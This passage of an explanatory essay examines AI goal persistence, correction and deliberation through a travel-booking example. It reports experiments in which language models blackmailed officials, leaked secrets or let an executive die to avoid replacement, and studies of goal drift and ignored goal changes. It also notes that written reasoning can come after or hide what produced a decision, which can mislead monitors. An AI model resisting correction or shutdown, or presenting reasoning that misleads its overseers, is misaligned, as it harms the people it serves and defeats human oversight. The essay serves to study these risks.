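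Suppose the system had a self-governing policy of treating a trip as worth arranging only while the customer wants it. If she cancelled, it would drop the trip and endorse doing so. If its policy were instead to get people to wherever they had promised to be, it might try to stop her from cancelling. Endorsement can therefore make a goal easier or harder to withdraw, depending on what the system endorses. A wanton, which has no opinion of its own goals, can also be dangerous because it can pursue them without one.

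It would be hard to tell whether a language model had such a policy. A model may say that it agrees with its instructions because people often say that they agree with theirs. The statement would be better evidence if it predicted which instructions the model still followed when they became inconvenient. A system might arrive at such policies by deliberating about ends.

### Goals in one component, planning in another

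Asking whether a system's goals are its own assumes that there is a single system that could own them. According to a 2024 proposal, an agent's goals, its awareness of its situation, its ability to plan and its means of acting could be in separate components. People already divide these tasks. A client tells a financial adviser what she wants, and the adviser makes a plan. An executor carries out the wishes of someone who has died.

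The travel system could work the same way, with a text file holding the goal, a language model making the plan, and a booking program carrying it out. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and needs written notes to remember what he is trying to do. If the customer cancels and someone deletes the file, the language model may have no other record of the trip.

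This suggests that developers could build a very good planner with no goals of its own. People can plan for goals they don't share, as when a homeowner works out how a burglar would get in. But according to the proposal, developers might find it difficult to train a strong general planner without also giving it some aim that could distort its plans. The proposal calls such aims "ulterior motives" and adds that people may also worry that developers inserted them deliberately.

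Even if the planner has no such motives, the combined system can still be an agentic planner in Carlsmith's sense. If the goal in the file is to get the customer there whatever happens, the system may look for ways around her cancellation. Keeping the goal in a file makes correction easier only if the customer or the operator can change the file and the system cannot.

### When the customer cancels

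A goal creates the same instrumental incentives whether it is the system's own or someone else's, because its origin doesn't affect whether power would help achieve it. Extra permissions that made the direct flight more likely to be on time would be useful to the travel system no matter who thought of the trip.

Persistence affects what the system does when the customer changes her mind. Suppose that cancelling returns the whole fare, so cancelling is worth 0. If the system's objective is for the customer to arrive on Tuesday, the direct flight is still worth its original 60 points. Ignoring her cancellation would serve this objective, and so would making it difficult for her to cancel. If the objective is instead for her to have whatever trip she currently wants, her arrival has no value once she has changed her mind. The flight is then worth −30, the cost of the fare, and the system cancels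 it. The customer could have set either objective, and both would have led to the same booking before she changed her mind.

The objective that follows her current wishes is safer, but it is worth 60 if she still wants the trip and 0 if she doesn't, so the system could gain by persuading her not to cancel. The system would need some further reason to leave the decision to her.

People also use "persistence" for something more desirable. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, define goal persistence as continuing to pursue a goal despite obstacles, by changing strategy when an approach fails. A good travel system treats an airline's cancellation as an obstacle and finds another flight, but it stops if the customer cancels the trip, because she has withdrawn the goal.

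Boddy and Joseph distinguish persistence from *preference rigidity*, which is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks. They propose to measure both from a language model's internal activity and adjust them with "agency sliders". An agent that ran critical infrastructure could then be persistent without being rigid. They have not yet tested the sliders, and an agent with flexible preferences might still refuse to give up its current task.

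Gervais and Nay tested how an AI agent persists when it meets obstacles. In 50 trials, the agent had to build a small web server with a login system while the experiment introduced missing software, permission errors, port conflicts and corrupted settings. The agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. It succeeded more often when it faced all four problems than when the problems were mild, apparently because it abandoned the failing tools and tried something new. The AI coding tool Claude Code largely designed and ran the experiment. Nobody told the agent to stop, so the results don't show whether it would have stopped.

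### Experiments on assigned goals

In the best-known experiments on resistance to correction, Lynch and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of email at fictional companies, where the models learned that someone planned to replace them or that the company's plans conflicted with their assigned goal. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reports that models from every developer tested sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when this was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. They often did so even when directly told not to.

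According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme scenario, a model could let the executive who planned to replace it die. According to a commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, DeepSeek-R1 did so 94% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the only model that never did. The commentary argues that the threat of replacement, and the incentives this creates for something that pursues goals, best explain the models' behaviour, without crediting the models with "true" intentions.

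The researchers had assigned the goals, such as protecting American interests, so the models did not need goals of their own to resist correction. But assigned goals do not explain all the results. Many models also chose blackmail when the company's aims did not conflict with their goal and it was replacing them only to get better performance. Some expressed distrust of the replacement, and others argued that keeping them was in the company's interest. They may have been trying to finish their assigned work, or training may have given them a tendency to protect themselves.

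The models may also have been responding to an artificial story. Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real. At the time, Anthropic had not seen such behaviour in real use. These rates describe models from early 2025 in scenarios that gave them few other options, so they are poor estimates of what later models would do.

Other experiments have found the opposite problem, in which agents fail to keep the goal they were given. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had agents manage a simulated stock portfolio. They told each agent either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions, then put pressure on it to do the other. All the agents drifted from their goals to some extent, and they drifted more if they had first spent a long time pursuing the competing goal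 as a means to their assigned one.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the test with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026). They scored drift from 0 to 1 according to how an agent split its budget. If an agent told to maximise profit had 80% of its budget in profitable stocks and 20% in low-emission ones, its drift was 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 0.2. Agents pursuing profit received messages such as a warning about polluted groundwater. Over 30 steps, only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted by more than a trivial amount.

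The newer models were less reliable when they took over a portfolio from GPT-4o-mini after that model had drifted from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a related test, agents had to minimise emissions first and then switch to pursuing profit. When they inherited GPT-4o-mini's history, most recognised the new goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but did not sell the low-emission stocks they already held. A travel system with the same fault would stop looking for hotels when the customer cancelled, but leave the flight booked.

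Menon and colleagues' *goal reversal* test most closely resembles the cancelled trip. An agent pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then rewrote its original instructions so that its goal for the next 10 steps was to minimise emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it reasoned before answering. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit.

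Nobody told the agents that anything had changed, so what looks like resistance to correction may not be. The new instructions replaced the old ones at the start of a long record of profitable trading. Menon and colleagues could not tell whether the models had missed the change or had chosen to follow their earlier behaviour. A customer who cancels would normally send a message, and these models might have obeyed one. The study covers models released up to late 2025, so it does not show how the agents of 2026 would respond.

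A system that responds to messages must also distinguish between senders. Menon and colleagues gave agents a profit goal in their main instructions, followed immediately by a user's request to minimise emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the main instructions in every run, while the Gemini models and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user. The Gemini models had switched goals reliably in the reversal test, whereas Qwen3-235B had failed to switch but was better than the Gemini models at following the main instructions. Obeying the right person and accepting a changed goal therefore seem to be partly separate abilities. A travel system needs both, because one that accepts a changed goal from anyone might cancel a trip at a hotel's request.

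Menon and colleagues warn that an agent that never drifts may be harder to correct, and that drift has so far limited how well a deceptive agent could pursue a long scheme. Drift may also sometimes be better than obedience. In another of their simulations, agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in an emergency room, although critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step. Most of the newer models followed this rule even under pressure to treat the sickest first. The researchers count this as success, but a nurse who thought about the rule might well refuse to follow it.

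## Deliberating about means and ends

A nurse who is told to treat insured patients first, and refuses because she thinks the rule is a bad one, has deliberated about ends. If she had accepted the rule and only considered which insured patient to see first, she would have been deliberating about means. Critics who say that AI systems don't deliberate could be denying either ability.

### Whether the trip is worth taking

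The travel system deliberates about means when it compares the direct flight, worth 60 points, with the connecting flight, worth 55. A search like this is arguably already deliberation, because it weighs the considerations for and against each option. Any system that meets Carlsmith's definition does something similar.

But the calculation starts from the assumption that arriving on time is worth 100 points. The system could not conclude from this calculation that arriving is worth nothing, because it has no other standard to judge by. Carlsmith's definition likewise requires a planner to have objectives, but not to be able to question them.

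Asking whether a trip is worth taking isn't always deliberation about ends. Suppose the system's objective is for the customer to win a contract, which is worth 100 points. Flying out to meet the client gives a 90% chance of winning it and costs 30 points, and a video call gives a 70% chance and costs nothing:

flight: 0.9 × 100 − 30 = 60

video call: 0.7 × 100 − 0 = 70

The system recommends the call and cancels the trip, having assessed the trip only as a way of winning the contract. To deliberate about ends, it would have to assess whether the contract was worth having, even though the contract was not a means to anything else the system valued.

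People ask such questions only some of the time. Someone who has formed an intention usually treats the matter as settled, as Bratman did after deciding to fly home, but can reconsider it.

### Checking one's own attitudes

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit describe an ability that deliberation about ends seems to need. Most agents, perhaps all except humans, may have beliefs only about objects in their surroundings. People also have beliefs about propositions. They can ask whether a proposition is true, what follows from it and how good the evidence for it is, and they may ask because they want their beliefs to be true and consistent. List and Pettit understand reasoning as this kind of questioning.

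The travel system's world model contains the number 0.9 for the direct flight, but the system has no beliefs about that number. A system that could reason might consider the proposition that the direct flight is on time 90% of the time, notice that the figure comes from summer records but the trip is in January, and look for winter records. It would be deliberately correcting its own belief before any late arrivals showed it was wrong.

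It might examine its evaluation in the same way. Suppose it treats an hour's delay as serious when a customer is flying to a meeting and as trivial when she is flying to see her mother. It could notice the difference and ask whether it is justified. But checking for consistency wouldn't settle which judgment to change, because changing either one could make the two cases agree.

List and Pettit do not require an agent to reason. Other agents manage with automatic processing. Humans share this processing, but can also improve on its results by reasoning.

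### The regress argument

McAninch (2015) discusses a stricter "guidance condition", associated with Christine Korsgaard, on which a person acts for a reason only if she recognises it as a reason. The condition is supposed to ensure that she is actively involved in what she does. If a driver brakes before she has registered the child in the road, the child explains why she braked, but one might doubt that she did so for a reason and could answer for it. The travel system would fail this condition too, since it never considers whether punctuality is a reason to book anything.

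One worry about the condition, which McAninch traces to Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder among others, is that it leads to a regress. People also deliberate for reasons. For example, someone may compare two flats because the decision is important. If acting for a reason always required deliberating first, she would have to deliberate about whether to compare the flats, and before that about whether to deliberate about it, and so on, so she could never start.

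Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that people must be able to think and act for reasons without deliberating. They consider deliberation a valuable tool, but one that people use through the same non-deliberative abilities it helps to improve. They extend the argument to views that require only that deliberation be possible. One could still reserve the word "agent" for creatures that sometimes deliberate, but that restriction would not follow from what it takes to act for a reason.

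The regress argument also applies to the common objection that AI can't deliberate because its underlying steps are only calculation. If human deliberation depends on processes that do not themselves deliberate, finding such processes in a machine doesn't show that the machine can't deliberate.

### Whether reflection would change a goal

A system that could question its ends might turn out to be less dangerous. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for existential risk neglects this possibility. They reconstruct the case from two premises:

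- *the singularity claim*: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control
- *the orthogonality thesis*: any level of intelligence can go with any goals

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but of different kinds of intelligence. The orthogonality thesis is true of *instrumental intelligence*, which is skill at finding means to a given goal. The singularity claim is about *general intelligence*, which resembles human intelligence, including the ability to reflect on goals and revise them, but goes further.

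In their view, the argument still fails if both premises refer to the same kind of intelligence. If both concern general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful, because someone brought up to spend their life counting grains of sand could reconsider and stop. If both concern instrumental intelligence, it is hard to see how the system would get out of control. A program like AlphaGo would first have to reason about things outside the game and realise, for instance, that it can't win if someone turns it off.

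Müller and Cannon ask why a program that could realise this would not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. An adult playing chess with a young child may see that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. The same question arises for Carlsmith's strategically aware planners, which take account of much more than a game.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that a superintelligent system could reflect on its final goals but would rarely change them. While reflecting, it still has its current goal, so it would judge any alternative by that goal. A paperclip maximizer considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, and would nearly always keep its original goal.

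The travel system would reason the same way about replacing its objective with spending as little as possible. The new objective would lead it to book the connecting flight, which is worth 55 points under its present objective. The present objective leads it to book the direct flight, which is worth 60, so it keeps that objective.

There are exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI orders the paperclip maximizer to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer refuses, the other AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the maximizer obeys, the other AI will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximizer changes its goal because doing so will lead to more paperclips.

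Häggström also answers that the Go program can consider the claim that killing all humans would be bad, other things being equal, just as it can consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means winning fewer games, the claim is false, because the number of wins is one of the things held equal. If "bad" means more suffering and less pleasure, the claim may be true, but the program has no reason to care. It does have a reason to care about being turned off, since that would stop it from winning. So it is not arbitrary that some of the program's thoughts affect its conduct and others don't.

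Häggström accepts that a strong form of moral realism would defeat this reply. It holds that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent system can discover them, and that knowing them would compel the system to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström also admits that his argument is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a system can have a stable final goal.

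Many of Carlsmith's planners may have no such goal. If the travel system that ranked trips by price on weekdays and by comfort at weekends tried to settle on one objective, the result might depend on the day. Häggström suggests that humans are flexible partly because they lack a clear view of their final goals, if they have any. AI agents with similarly unclear goals might change them on reflection too. His reply therefore shows that a system could reflect and still be dangerous, but it doesn't show that reflection would leave every system's goals unchanged.

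### Whether written reasoning is deliberation

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they act. A travel agent built on such a model might write that the direct flight is expensive, that the customer hates being late, and that perhaps the meeting could be a phone call. This looks like deliberation about both the flight and the trip. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet 2026) argues that the model is not deliberating about either one.

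A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token, and a sampling step then picks one, usually with some randomness. The same prompt may therefore lead to "direct" one time and "connecting" another. Keshet argues that this variation is not choice, because randomness makes an action less predictable but does not make it the system's own.

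Models that reason at length repeat the same process. They may generate several lines of reasoning and select one, usually because it is likely, agrees with the others or gets a high score from some external procedure. According to Keshet, they do not recognise any of what they generate as a reason.

Keshet's larger subject is moral responsibility. For Keshet, a responsible agent must have thoughts that are meaningful to the agent itself. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only for the people who use it, and Keshet thinks the same is true of a language model's text. A responsible agent must also be able to regard its actions as its own and answer for them. But a model may write that people ought to keep their promises in one conversation and justify breaking them in another, without treating either statement as binding.

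The point about randomness is correct, but sampling is only the last step. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a model can compute its probabilities without any randomness, although small differences between sampled tokens can lead an agent to different plans and outcomes. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) labelled two moral alternatives "1" and "2" and read off the probability that a model gave to each label. One of the models, Llama 4, generated no text. With the settings fixed, the same prompt always gives the same probabilities. If a language model chooses anything, it presumably does so in the computation that produces these probabilities. Showing that sampling isn't choosing does not rule this out.

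Keshet's separate argument about that computation is that models learn to predict text from statistical patterns in human writing, and never sample during training. This leaves out the reinforcement learning that developers now also use. Each step still follows learned patterns, but the regress argument gives us reason to expect that human deliberation also consists of steps that aren't deliberate.

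Keshet may still be right that the text means nothing to the model, and this could matter for deciding whom to blame. But to forecast what the system will do, we need to know whether the written reasoning affects its behavior.

### The belief-action gap

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) investigates this with GPT-OSS-20B, the model that Arghal and colleagues had studied. The model had to cross a 9-by-9 grid and fetch a key to open a door on the way. The researchers wanted to know whether it made bad moves because it misjudged its situation, valued the wrong outcome, or failed to act on what it represented.

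Researchers used probes on an AI agent's internal activity to estimate its beliefs about where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They used its moves to infer how much it valued each situation. The *belief-action gap* is the difference in value between the best move given those beliefs and the move the agent made.

Suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the agent is on square A and a 20% chance that it is on square B. Moving up leads to a situation worth 1 from A and 0 from B, and moving left leads to one worth 0 from A and 1 from B. Moving up is then worth 0.8 on average and moving left 0.2. If the model moves left, the gap between its move and the better one is 0.6.

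Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers made the model move without reasoning and 0.268 after it reasoned. But in situations the probes had not been trained on, they identified the agent's square 34.8% of the time before the model reasoned and 13.1% afterwards. Reasoning seems to have made the model's moves fit its beliefs better without making those beliefs more precise.

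The inferred values are a weak point in this comparison because they predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, against 25% for guessing. The larger gap before reasoning may partly reflect a poor estimate of the model's values. More direct evidence comes from three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway.

To find out when the model settled on a move, Okcu and colleagues interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose immediately. Its preferred move changed six times on average and then settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions the reasoning stated a definite choice, and the preference had almost always settled before that statement, typically 523 tokens earlier. They cite 2026 studies by Boppana and colleagues and by Scalena and colleagues that also found that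 reasoning models can settle on an answer well before they stop writing.

Some written reasoning may therefore come after the decision it appears to lead to. It may also leave out what produced the decision. For example, a travel agent could write three paragraphs about punctuality but book the direct flight because it was first on the list. Okcu and colleagues cite 2023 studies of this problem by Turpin and colleagues and by Lanham and colleagues.

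Changing the text still had a large effect. In one experiment, the researchers showed the model one situation and gave it the beginning of its reasoning from another, in which it had made a different move. When they then forced it to choose, it gave the move that matched the inserted reasoning an average probability of about 0.60 to 0.67, and its original move in the situation shown only 0.13 to 0.17.

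In another experiment, researchers added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. The model always switched if the move it would otherwise have made had a probability below 0.7 at that point. Even when that probability was 0.95 or more, it switched 62.5% of the time. Adding a neutral sentence changed its preference in only 9.6% of cases.

Editing the model's internal activity did much less. Okcu and colleagues could use the activity over the last dozen tokens to predict fairly well how decided the model was. But when they pushed this activity in a direction associated with a particular move, the model made that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than after a random push. Replacing all of this activity with activity from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases. Other edits might have worked better, so the model may still use what this activity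 represents.

The written reasoning evidently affects what this model does, but the model doesn't seem to evaluate it as a careful person would. The added sentence included no reason for the recommended move, and the borrowed reasoning was about a different situation. The model also didn't usually change its preference after correcting a mistake. Only 14 of its 682 changes of preference came with any change in whether its reports about its situation were correct. GPT-OSS-20B is a small model from 2025, and stronger ones may be better at detecting when an argument doesn't fit.

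Someone who monitors an agent by reading its reasoning can therefore learn something about what it will do, but may miss a decision that appears late in the text or not at all.

### Goals that change on reflection

The model in the grid deliberated only about means, if it deliberated at all, because the researchers had set its goal. There is much less evidence on deliberation about ends. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) describes *self-reflection* as the ability to evaluate oneself as an agent in the world and cause oneself to change. At the time, Ward knew of no work that tested AI systems for this ability, and thought it unclear whether any system had it. It is also unclear how a model would change itself. It might revise its goals in its written reasoning, but the change might then disappear with the text. Or it might need to keep learning while in use.

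Suppose a travel-booking system could deliberate about its ends and change its objective. It might conclude that nobody should fly where a train would do, and start booking trains. Some customers would consider this an improvement and others a fault. The system might instead start to resist cancellations. An operator who had checked a thousand bookings beforehand would have learned how the system pursued its old objective, but perhaps very little about the new one.

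Ward thinks a system with this ability could be substantially harder to align and control. An unfamiliar environment might prompt it to reconsider its values after training. Overly coercive control might itself give it reasons to reject its current goals.

Häggström pictures a system's changing goals as a path through the space of possible goals. The path could end almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but every path leads to the same place if the strong form of moral realism is right. A third possibility is that there are a limited number of endpoints. Developers would then have to find out which were good and give the system initial goals that led to one of them.

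Even reaching the true morality might end badly for people. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of what would follow if the true morality were to maximise pleasure. A superintelligent system that acted on it would have strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as possible into whatever feels the most pleasure, and human brains are far from the best arrangement for that.

Carlsmith's argument about power applies at every point along such a path, because power could help with whatever objective the system has at the time. A system that had not yet decided what to pursue might have another reason to gather resources and keep its options open, because doing so would help with whichever goal it chose. Reflection would make the system less likely to seize power only if it led to goals that power would do little to advance, or to scruples strong enough to outweigh the benefits of power.
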